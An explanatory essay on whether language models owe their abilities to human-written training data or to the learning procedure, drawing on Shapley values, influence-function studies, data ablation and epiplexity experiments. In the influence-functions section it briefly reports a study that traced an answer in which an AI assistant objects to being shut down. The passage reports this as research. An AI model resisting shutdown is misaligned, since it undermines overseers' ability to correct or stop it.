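A supporter of the corpus view can accept that prediction is demanding and argue that this is only because the text is. A network trained to predict random letters would have the same objective and gain nothing from it. Reasoning helps a model predict the detective novel because a novelist worked out the crime and planted the clues. In the conversation with Huang, Sutskever also said that having a model "think out loud" before answering is extremely effective, and people have written down many examples of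 reasoning for a model to copy. However, this reply fits the results section less well. Scientists wrote that section, but the results depended on how the world works. If a model learns to predict results that surprised the scientists, it has learned something about the world that they did not know when they began.

### The learner and the teacher

People also get most of what they know from others, and we still call them intelligent. Alan Turing relied on this comparison in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 paper that introduced the Turing test. He suggested that researchers write a program to imitate a child's mind and then educate it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult's. He thought an adult mind came from its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. To find a good initial state, researchers would try one child machine after another and keep what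 worked, much as evolution does but faster. A teacher would then educate the machine with rewards, punishments, and instructions in some symbolic language.

In the same paper, Turing answers Lovelace's remark that a machine originates nothing. He asks who can be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the result of following well-known general principles. If dependence on teachers ruled out originality, people could not be original either.

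In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that if a language model is a next-token predictor, then a person, described at the same level, is a predictor of what they will sense next. At levels where that description doesn't fit a person, he argues, it doesn't fit the model either.

Turing's own description of a child's brain fits poorly with the procedure view, though. He guessed that it is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." If so, most of what the brain eventually contains comes from the child's teachers.

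People also learn from far fewer words than language models do. Sutskever estimated that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, and the Olmo 3 pretraining corpus is several thousand times larger. We admire children partly because they learn so much from so little, so a learner that needs thousands of lifetimes of text deserves less of that admiration. The comparison is not quite fair, because children also learn from what they see and touch, while a text model learns only from words.

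The comparison with people is a good reason not to deny that a model is intelligent merely because it learned from us, but it gives only weak support to the claim that the learning procedure is the source of the model's intelligence. Examiners grade what a student can do, and they would give the same mark whether the ability came from talent, hard work or an excellent teacher.

### Sutton and Silver on experience

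Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, is among the best-known defenders of general learning methods. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he describes a pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program, and it helps for a while. Then progress stalls, and a more general method that can use much more computing power overtakes the program.

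The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods that used more computation and less built-in knowledge won a 1970s competition against programs with detailed knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that researchers should build only the methods for finding knowledge, and wants systems that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered."

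Some people see language models as the latest example of this lesson because they apply a general method on an enormous scale, but the text they learn from is full of what people have already discovered. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton acknowledged both points and predicted that systems that learn from their own experience would eventually overtake language models. When Patel pointed out that the models could solve difficult mathematical problems, Sutton replied that mathematics is a matter of computation, much like planning, whereas knowledge of the physical world requires a system to learn the consequences of its actions.

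Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go programs, shares this view. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that relying on human data limits what a system can achieve. Developers have used most of the high-quality text, or soon will, and it doesn't contain theorems and inventions that people have yet to discover. Relying on human judges adds another limit. If an expert scores a cake recipe by reading it, the system can never learn that a recipe the expert dislikes would have been delicious. Silver and Sutton would rather have somebody bake the cake, eat it and report how it tasted. They call this kind of feedback a grounded reward, because it measures a consequence of what the system did.

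Silver and Sutton use history to illustrate the limit on systems that learn from people. A system that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits. One trained 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses and testing them against the world, and they think a machine would have to do the same. Researchers could test part of this claim by training a model only on text from before 1900, giving it the measurements that led physicists to quantum theory, and seeing how it explained them.

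Their main mathematical example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning, using a program that checks each step. Defenders of the corpus view answer that people supplied the first proofs and built the checking program, without which the rest would have been impossible.

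Sutton has continued to criticize language models, which he considers roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an episode of Sequoia Capital's podcast. Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data, the artificial examples that developers use for training, "a big mistake." They think the world is so much more complex than any learner or simulator that a learner has to keep updating its approximations. Sutton finds it odd that language models stop learning when training ends, and he sees "continual learning" as just learning.

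Silver and Sutton therefore think that the learning procedure supplies intelligence in general, but their account of language models is close to Gopnik's. All three think that models that only imitate people cannot find things out by acting on the world. *The Bitter Lesson* is good support for the power of general methods, but anyone who cites it to credit the training of language models has to explain why Sutton thinks that training is the wrong approach.

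The claim that human-centred systems "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge" now needs qualifying, since Claude has been used to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This does not refute the wider argument, because developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers as well as on human text, and Silver and Sutton already counted such methods as a step towards learning from experience.

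They also concede two points that help the corpus view. The first is that experience and human data are not exact opposites, because a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. The second is that earlier systems mastered board games and video games by trial and reward but did not move from these closed problems to open-ended ones, while models trained on human text achieved much greater breadth. According to Physics World (2025), Silver told an audience that giving a system what people already know does not solve the most important problem in AI, because the system still has to learn to solve problems without that help. He has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that aims to do without human data altogether, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

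## The view that credit has no single division

A language model needs both its corpus and its learning procedure. Supporters of the joint view think neither accounts for a definite percentage of the model's ability until somebody specifies a comparison. Their best argument comes from an older dispute about human heredity.

### Lewontin on genes and environment

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) describes two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one lays bricks and the other prepares the mortar, we can't work out who contributed more by comparing the volumes of bricks and mortar. Lewontin argued that, for the same reason, nobody can say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes and how many from his environment.

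Geneticists had instead measured how much of the variation in height across a population goes with differences in genes, a share they call heritability, and how much goes with differences in environment. Lewontin objected that these shares depend on which people are in the population and where they live. If everybody had the same genes, all the variation would come from the environment, but genes would still matter as much to each person's height.

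He preferred to plot a trait against the environment separately for each genetic type. The lines often cross. In one experiment on fruit flies, some types survived better than others at one temperature and worse at another. A study that ranked the types only in the cold would not show that warmth reverses the ranking.

The same can be true of training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which developers had a limited supply of web text and trained models on it several times. Carefully filtered text gave better results at first, but unfiltered text did better once the models had repeated the smaller, filtered collection too often. Which text is better therefore depends on how long training lasts, which is part of the procedure.

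### Dividing 70 points

Suppose a test gives the following scores to models made from two corpora and two learning procedures.

| | Weak procedure | Good procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak data | 20 | 40 |
| Good data | 30 | 90 |

If every laboratory used the good corpus, their models would score 30 or 90, and every difference would come from the procedure. If they all used the good procedure, their models would score 40 or 90, and every difference would come from the data. The model that scores 90 is the same in both cases, so comparing laboratories cannot show how much of its ability comes from its data.

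Lewontin also pointed out that removing one source of variation can increase the total. With one laboratory in each cell of the table, the standard deviation of the scores is 26.9. If all four laboratories get the good corpus, two score 30 and two score 90, and the standard deviation rises to 30.

There is still a standard way to divide a joint result. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. Add the players one at a time, and credit each with the increase when they join. The **Shapley value** is a player's average credit over every possible order. Shapley proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

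- The shares add up to the total.
- Players who make the same difference get the same share.
- A player who never makes a difference gets nothing.
- If the same players play two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in each.

Here the players are better data and a better procedure, and together they raise the score from 20 to 90, a gain of 70 points. If the data improves first, it adds 10 points and the procedure then adds 60. If the procedure improves first, it adds 20 and the data then adds 50. The Shapley values are

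data: (10 + 50) / 2 = 30

procedure: (60 + 20) / 2 = 40.

On their own, the two improvements add 10 and 20 points. The other 40 points appear only when both are present. The Shapley value splits those 40 equally as a rule of fairness, and no measurement could show that 20 of them belong to the data.

The shares also depend on the starting point. Suppose we replace the weak data with random letters, so that the model scores zero with either procedure. The good data then adds 30 points with the weak procedure and 90 with the good one, an average of 60. The good procedure adds nothing with random letters and 60 points with good data, an average of 30. We could also replace the weak procedure with no training, which again gives a score of zero.

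| Starting point | Data's share | Procedure's share |
|---|---|---|
| Weak data, weak procedure | 30 | 40 |
| Random letters, weak procedure | 60 | 30 |
| Weak data, no training | 25 | 65 |
| Random letters, no training | 45 | 45 |

All four rows describe the same final model. Someone who compares it with a model that never saw human text will mostly credit the corpus, and someone who compares it with an untrained network will mostly credit the procedure.

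The division of credit also depends on how many ingredients we count. Suppose the good procedure consists of a larger network and more computation, and neither helps without the other. If we count them separately, there are three ingredients and six possible orders, and each ingredient gets 23.3 points. The data's share falls from 30 points to 23.3, although no score has changed.

### Which comparison to use

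A laboratory deciding what to improve next should start from the system it has. If both its data and its procedure are weak, a better procedure adds 20 points and better data adds 10. If it already has the good procedure, better data adds 50. The laboratory also has to consider what each improvement costs.

The data that helped most in the past is not necessarily the best data to add now. Matlin and colleagues point out that a model may have already learned what a document can teach it, while other material becomes useful only after the model has learned the prerequisites. They also distinguish between removing a document, giving it more weight, and replacing the whole mixture of data. An estimate of the effect of one of these changes does not justify making a different one.

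Deciding whom to pay is harder. If each contributor is paid for what would be lost without them, the payments can be too high or too low. Going back to the weak data would lower the best model's score by 50 points, and going back to the weak procedure would lower it by 60, so contributors would be paid for 110 points when the total gain was only 70. If two documents state the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, so neither author would be paid, even though the model could not have learned the fact without at least one of them. The Shapley value avoids both problems, because its shares always add up to the total and the two authors would each get half the credit for the fact. It is a reasonable basis for payment if everyone can agree on the starting point.

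An exact calculation needs a separate training run for every combination of contributors, so ten groups of documents need 1,024 runs. Doing this for each of the 3.87 billion documents in the Olmo 3 corpus is impossible.

For a forecast, the useful comparison is between today's systems and the ones developers are likely to build. Estimates of how much past progress came from data, algorithms and computing power help only if these three factors continue to combine in the same way.

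### Removing data and retraining

The most direct way to find out whether a capability depends on certain data is to remove the data and retrain the model, which researchers call data ablation. Rathi and Radford (2026) used this method on medical knowledge in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained a program to label the medical tokens in a collection of educational web pages, hid those tokens, and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on the rest.

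The largest model then scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, but did no worse in other subjects. Rathi and Radford also calculated that a model trained on unfiltered data would need only about 1/7,000 as much computation to predict medical text equally well. The gap was narrower for smaller models. Removing the same data therefore had a larger effect when the learning procedure used more computation, which is the kind of interaction that Lewontin described.

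Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, removed data from an even simpler system. They trained small language models on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic consisted of worked examples, single sums, explanations in words and short computer programs. The training data included single operations and problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test had 200 problems of this missing kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and then multiplying by 3. The main model learned to solve all of them.

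Lee and colleagues then resumed training from a point where the skill was just emerging, leaving out a different form of arithmetic in each run.

| Data removed | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection of the same size | 148 |
| Explanations in words | 144 |
| Computer programs | 139 |
| Single sums | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The model needed the worked examples here, but perhaps partly to learn how to set out an answer, because they had the same layout as the test. None of the examples contained an add-then-multiply problem, so the model still had to generalise.

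In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one model on computer code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either dataset, and then gave both the same arithmetic lessons. The model that began with code solved 130 problems and the other solved 26. An evaluation of the arithmetic lessons alone would therefore have depended heavily on which model received them.

### Influence functions

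Nobody can retrain a large model once for each document. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. It comes from statistics in the 1970s, and researchers began to use it on neural networks in 2017. For a document *z* and a quantity *f*, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a certain answer, the influence is

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*).

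Here *θ* is the trained weights, and ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) is the gradient of the loss on document *z*. The gradient points in the direction that makes the model worse at predicting the document, and the minus sign reverses it. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus curves around the trained weights. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the reversed gradient into a change in the weights. This change is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and small in directions where moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on other documents. ∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ then converts the change in the weights into a change in *f*. Dividing by the number of documents gives the estimated effect of adding one more copy of *z*, and removing *z* has the opposite effect.

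In a toy example, the corpus is the numbers 2, 4 and 6, and the model is a single number *θ* with a loss of ½(*θ* − *x*)² for each number *x*. The best *θ* is the average, 4. At that point, the gradient for the number 6 is 4 − 6 = −2, and the Hessian is 1. If *f* is *θ*, the influence of the 6 is 2, so removing it should lower *θ* by 2/3. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives *θ* = 3, so the true change is 1. The estimate is too small because the formula is an approximation for tiny changes to the corpus, and we removed a third of it. When one document is removed from millions, this error almost disappears.

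Large networks introduce more serious errors. The formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights, but developers usually stop before that, and there may be no single best set. The Hessian is also enormous, with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to a model of that size. They treated each layer as independent and approximated its part of the Hessian with much smaller matrices. They also added a term that keeps the weights close to their trained values, left out the attention layers, and searched only a fraction of the corpus. They acknowledge that the result describes a small adjustment to the finished model better than it describes training a new one.

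The study covered four models, ranging from 810 million to 52 billion weights. In the model with 22 billion, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. But no single passage explained an answer. In the eight cases plotted, adding another copy of even the most influential passage would have multiplied the answer's probability by less than 2.7.

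The influential passages also changed with the size of the model. One test used an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", and were about subjects like the history of the Anglican church. For the largest model, they included a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer asks its crew to stay.

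Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare factual recall with reasoning. Two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights and the same training data, each answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line between two points. The researchers ranked five million documents by their influence on each answer and looked for the answer in the top 500.

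| Answer found in the top 500 documents | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions | 7.4% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, the influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. Explanations or code for finding a slope were among the larger model's 100 most influential documents for all 20 slope questions. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, while the answers to most factual questions depended on different documents.

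Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying a general method from many documents instead of retrieving answers. They searched only a sample of the corpus, so they may have missed rare documents that contained the answers. They consider this unlikely because the sample contained documents with steps of many of the arithmetic answers, and those documents did not rank highly. Supporters of the corpus view can rightly say that people wrote down the method, and supporters of the procedure view that the model learned to use it on new numbers.

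### Checking the estimates

These findings depend on whether influence functions identify documents that matter. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. One reason they give is that a model's weights can change without its behaviour changing.

Later researchers checked the method by retraining models, and some got better results. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how small models learn 15 features of English grammar, such as the rule that makes "most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" correct and "noticed herself" wrong. For each feature, they set aside the sentences that contained it and identified the 60,000 most influential sentences among the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. Retraining without those 60,000 sentences reduced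 accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing similar sentences chosen at random. The models therefore learned some grammar from sentences that did not contain the feature being tested.

Facts are harder to trace. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that named both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, or in many cases just one half. On facts that Wikipedia supports, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed every sentence that named both halves of a fact, and the model still got many facts right in Persian, including some that it got wrong in English.

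Sindlinger and colleagues then looked at facts that the first model had learned and the second had not. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, only 19% named both halves of the fact, while 66% named just one. They warn that paying authors based on such estimates could be unfair. Redundant text also makes attribution less accurate, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026).

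The most important result for the joint view comes from Lee and colleagues, who used a more exact method that follows training step by step. Over short stretches of training, its scores predicted the effect of removing data very well. But when the researchers repeated the training on the same passages with different random starting numbers, a different optimiser or a different number of passages per step, the ranking of individual passages was almost unrelated to the first, with correlations of at most 0.09. A passage that was crucial in one run could be unimportant in the next, so its author's share of the credit would depend on details of the procedure that had nothing to do with the writing.

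The pattern for whole types of data did carry over. Worked examples and single sums had the strongest effects in every version. This suggests that researchers can credit a type of data more reliably than a particular text, at least in small models. That would support paying large groups of authors, and it makes Lanier's hope of identifying the few people who mattered most to an answer look less realistic.

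### Is the joint view an evasion?

Critics can object that "it depends on the comparison" avoids the question. Philosophers have had the same argument about heritability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, most philosophers of biology agree with Lewontin that heritability is misleading about the genetic causes of human traits. Neven Sesardic strongly disagrees, and others defend more limited uses. Egeland, for example, accepts that heritability measures are local and depend on context, but argues that we can still learn something about causes from them.

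In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, Northcott (2006) holds that it makes no sense to divide the credit for one individual's trait between genes and environment, but that one of them may well be responsible for more of the variation across a population. This position works well for AI. Data could explain most of the differences between this year's language models, even though it makes no sense to say that any one model owes 60% of its ability to data.

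Evidence could count against the joint view, so it is not an evasion. If the model with good data and a good procedure scored 50 instead of 90, better data would add 10 points and a better procedure 20, whichever came first. Credit for the gain would then have a single correct division, and Lewontin accepted that his argument does not apply to such cases. The view therefore depends on whether data and procedure interact strongly, which researchers can measure. They have to say which scale they are using, because the result can depend on it. Scores of 20, 30, 40 and 60 show an interaction in points but none in ratios, since better data multiplies the score by 1.5 with either procedure.

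AI researchers are in a much better position to do this than geneticists. Nobody can raise the same child in ten environments, but a laboratory can train the same network on ten corpora and ten networks on the same corpus. The cost makes this impractical for the largest models, but the experiments on medical text and arithmetic showed clear interactions in small models.

The objection is fair against anyone who uses the joint view to dismiss every question about credit. Some of these questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a model could have done without human writing, or whether its learning procedure found an answer that was not already in the corpus. Dividing up a test score does not answer either question.

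## Whether computation can add to what the data contain

Two correct theorems seem to show that no learning procedure can get more out of a corpus than people put into it, but neither accounts for how long a calculation takes.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures information in bits. The result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit. The mutual information of X and W, written I(X;W), is the number of bits that knowing X tells us about W on average. Let W be something we want to know, X the data we have collected about it, and Y anything we calculate from X. The data processing inequality is

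I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W).

Suppose W is the result of a coin toss, and X is the report of a witness who is right 90% of the time. The report contains 0.53 bits of information about the toss. We can translate it, summarise it or train a network on a million copies of it, but the result will never contain more than those 0.53 bits about the toss. A second witness would add information by supplying new data.

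Since Y is computed entirely from X, the two together contain no more information about W than X alone. Y cannot contain more than the two together, so it cannot contain more than X. This holds for any calculation, however long, even one that uses random numbers, as long as they have nothing to do with W.

For a language model, X is the corpus, Y is the trained weights, and W could be any fact about the world. If the corpus contains no information about a mountain's height, the model cannot learn that height from training. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that train on their own output, which can contain no new information about the world. But the paper calls this argument "too pessimistic on its own", because training on artificial text often works very well. It proposes that a model can keep improving as long as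 some outside signal, such as the result of an experiment, provides information the model lacks.

The data processing inequality gives no reason to think that a model trained on human mathematics cannot prove something new. The inequality concerns things that could have turned out differently, but whether 8,633 is a prime number is fixed. In Shannon's theory a fixed fact carries no information, so for mathematical facts the inequality reduces to the statement that zero is no greater than zero.

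### Kolmogorov complexity

The second theorem applies to single objects, such as one particular file. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than to list them. If f is a procedure that turns one file into another, and K(f) is the length of the shortest program for it, then

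K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

Here c is the small extra length needed to join two programs, and it does not depend on x. The theorem is true because attaching the shortest program for f to the shortest program that prints x gives a program that prints f(x). The shortest program for f(x) therefore cannot be longer than this combined program.

If x is the corpus and f is the training code, including its random seed, then f(x) is the trained model. The model therefore contains no more information than the corpus and the code together. For Lovelace's engine, f is the set of 25 cards and x is the number 1,000, so the thousandth Bernoulli number adds almost no information to them.

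In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) find this conclusion hard to accept for AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's code are short, so by Kolmogorov's measure its megabytes of trained weights contain very little information.

The measure gives such results because it ignores running time. A short program can find a proof of any theorem by checking every possible string of symbols, shortest first, until it reaches a valid proof. By this measure, even a proof that took people centuries to find is hardly more complex than the statement it proves, and two thousand years of mathematics have added almost nothing to the axioms.

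### Two primes and their product

Yudkowsky's example of a page that lists products of primes shows what the theorems leave out. The primes 89 and 97 determine the product 8,633, and the product determines the primes. In Shannon's theory, the order in which we learn them makes no difference to the total:

H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y).

H(X) is our uncertainty about X in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once we know X. Let X be two random primes of about 300 digits each, and Y their product. Predicting the primes takes about 2,000 bits, and H(Y|X) is then zero because we can multiply them to get the product. Predicting the product first also takes about 2,000 bits, and H(X|Y) is zero because the product determines the primes. In practice, however, predicting the primes from the product takes hundreds more bits, because factoring such a large number is impractical.

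Finzi and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for learners with limited computing time. They assume that some ways of scrambling data are quick to carry out but impractical to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on the same unproven assumption.

A calculation can also increase the randomness that a learner with limited computing power faces. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a long string that no practical test can distinguish from coin tosses. To anyone without the key, nearly all of the string's bits are unpredictable. The calculation has created information in a sense, but there is nothing in it to learn. A useful measure of what computation adds therefore has to separate patterns from noise.

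### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues separate them with a two-part code. Imagine sending a dataset X to somebody in two steps. The first step is to send a program P that gives a probability to every possible dataset. The second is to send the data in a code based on those probabilities, in which likelier datasets get shorter codes. A dataset with a probability of 1/8, for example, takes three bits. The total length is

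|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is an average over the datasets that the source might produce. The program also has to finish within a time limit, T. Among those that do, the best program is the one with the smallest total. Its length is the **epiplexity** of the data, and the second part of the total is the **time-bounded entropy**. Epiplexity measures the structure a limited learner can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

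Here are four invented programs for the same data.

| Program | Length | Bits still needed for the data | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all patterns | 50 | 10,000 | 10,050 | one second |
| Uses rough patterns | 400 | 7,000 | 7,400 | one minute |
| Uses detailed patterns | 1,500 | 5,000 | 6,500 | one hour |
| Simulates the source exactly | 200 | 0 | 200 | one century |

With a limit of one day, the third program is best, so the epiplexity is 1,500 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 5,000 bits. With a limit of two minutes, the epiplexity is 400 bits and the entropy is 7,000. With no limit, the epiplexity is 200 bits and the entropy is zero. Most of the structure has disappeared because somebody who can run the simulation doesn't need the patterns.

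Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the researchers train neural networks and estimate how much each one has learned. The simpler of their two methods uses the loss curve, a graph of the loss during training. For each training token, they take the model's loss when it first processed the token and subtract the loss the finished model would have on it. The sum of these differences is roughly the area between the curve and its final level.

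Suppose we train three models on 5,000 tokens each and record the average loss, in bits per token, over each successive thousand.

| Data | Loss over each thousand tokens | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Rich in patterns | 8, 6, 5, 4, 4 | 7,000 bits |
| Repetitive | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1,000 bits |
| Random | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 bits |

In the first row, the losses exceed the final level by 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0 bits per token. Each stretch has a thousand tokens, so the excess totals 7,000 bits. Another 5,000 tokens of the same kind would still need 4 bits each, so their time-bounded entropy is 20,000 bits.

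Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is not rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which does not reliably bound the difference. Their more careful method trains a second network on samples from the first and counts the bits needed to specify those samples. This method usually takes two to ten times as long and gives estimates several times smaller. The two methods still rank datasets in mostly the same order.

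### Rules of eight bits

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. As with the lamp and its three switches, there are 256 possible rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. Under rule 15, for example, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value.

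Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells and applied one of three rules 48 times. They trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens of data for each rule.

| Rule | Behaviour | Loss during training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Patterns slide along the row | Falls quickly, then stops | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparent chaos | Does not fall | Low | High |
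| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Keeps falling slowly | High | Medium |

The three programs are almost identical and take the same time to run, yet only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. People chose the rules and wrote the code, but the data contained no human examples to copy. So a few bits of human input and some computation can produce either rich or useless training data.

The models probably learned a set of shortcuts from rule 54. Small structures move along the row and collide in regular ways, and a model that recognises them can predict roughly where they will end up without working through all 48 steps. In a further experiment, some models wrote out the intermediate steps. With little computation, they did worse than the models that predicted the last row directly. Above a certain amount of computation, they suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply,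 probably because they had learned the rule itself. Finzi and colleagues do not expect this to happen with text. In principle, a simulation of physics could replace much of what a model learns from text, but no real computer could run one.

### Learning more than the generating program contains

A model trained to predict data may learn to do more than the process that produced the data, though people often assume it can at best match that process. In Sutskever's informal example, a model that predicts the culprit's name in a detective novel has to work out who did it, which the novelist never had to do. Finzi and colleagues built a version of this example in which they knew exactly what the process contained.

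Their program generates a random table that gives, for each of eight symbols, the probability of every symbol that might come next. It uses the table to write a sequence of 512 symbols. The program then removes the entries for some symbols, and the model sees the rest of the table followed by the sequence. Suppose the entries for D are missing, and so far A has followed D three times and B has followed it once. A good predictor will give A a high probability the next time D appears. The program never makes an estimate like this, because it has the whole table.

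The models first learned to use the entries they could see. Later they also learned to estimate the missing entries from the sequence, and their final loss matched the best achievable by combining the two strategies. Epiplexity was highest when only some entries were missing, so that the models needed both strategies.

The models therefore learned a method that the source of their data did not use. This undermines the argument that a model trained on human text cannot have any skill the text's writers lacked. The result does not show which skills a model will learn, and the researchers had designed the task to favor one particular skill.

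A harder version shows how much computation such a skill can require. The researchers applied rule 30 four times to a row of 32 cells, hid some of the starting cells, and trained a model to predict the result. The loss settled at one bit for each hidden cell, the lowest level that Shannon's theory allows. The computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the model were trying every combination of their values.

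### Chess games in two orders

Finzi and colleagues also trained models on a large collection of online chess games, written in two orders. In one, the moves came before the final position. This order is easier because anyone can work out the position by following the moves. In the other, the position came first, and the model had to predict the moves that led to it.

By Shannon's measure, both versions contain the same information. With little computation, the models learned roughly the same amount from each. With more computation, the position-first version had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, meaning that it was harder to predict but the models learned more from it.

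The researchers then trained both models further on two new tasks. The models were about equally accurate at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but the model that had seen positions first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. The people who played the games contributed the same to both models, so the difference came from how the researchers arranged the data.

Another of their comparisons supports the corpus view more. They estimated the epiplexity of web text, chess games and small photographs, using the same number of tokens and the same amount of computation for each. Text had the most epiplexity and photographs had the least, because over 99% of the information in the photographs was unpredictable detail. If epiplexity measures what a model can learn from data, human writing is an unusually good source to learn from.

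### Training on automata before text

The idea that a model could gain general skills from automata is older than epiplexity. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained many models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each on the output of a single cellular automaton. They then froze all but the first and last layers of each model and trained those two layers on three new tasks. Two were reasoning puzzles in which the model had to continue a sequence of shapes. The shapes changed colour in the easier puzzle, and also moved and rotated in the harder one. The third task was to predict the next move in games between strong chess players.

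Models trained on complex rules generally did better than those trained on uniform or repetitive ones, though some chaotic rules also gave poor results. Zhang and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" between order and chaos and conjecture that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity."

Their evidence supports the more modest claim that the automata made the networks easier to train for these tasks but did not replace the training. Nearly all the models eventually solved the reasoning puzzles, so the researchers compared how quickly they reached 80% accuracy. The chess models had to learn from human games before they could predict a move.

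More recent studies use artificial data as a short warm-up before ordinary pretraining. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used the output of simple programs that sort lists, remove duplicates or produce balanced brackets. In some cases this output made up only 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data. Models given the warm-up could reach the same loss as models without it using 55% of the usual amount of text, 67% of the computer code or 86% of the mathematics. In smaller tests, shuffling the artificial sequences removed the benefit, which shows that their structure mattered.

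Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used more elaborate automata on a grid, with a new random rule for each sequence. To predict a sequence, a model had to work out its rule from the earlier steps. A warm-up on 164 million tokens from these sequences helped more than one on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Compared with no warm-up, the automata warm-up reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to 6%. The effect on reasoning was smaller, with the share of school mathematics problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rising from 36.6% to 37.9%.

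A separate group, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), tested the idea on larger models, with up to 7 billion weights, in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They compared several warm-ups for models with 3 billion weights and averaged the results over ten tests and four pretraining corpora.

| Warm-up | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Brackets | +1.3 points |
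| Cellular automata | +1.2 points |
| Ordinary text | +0.2 points |
| Removing duplicates | −7.2 points |

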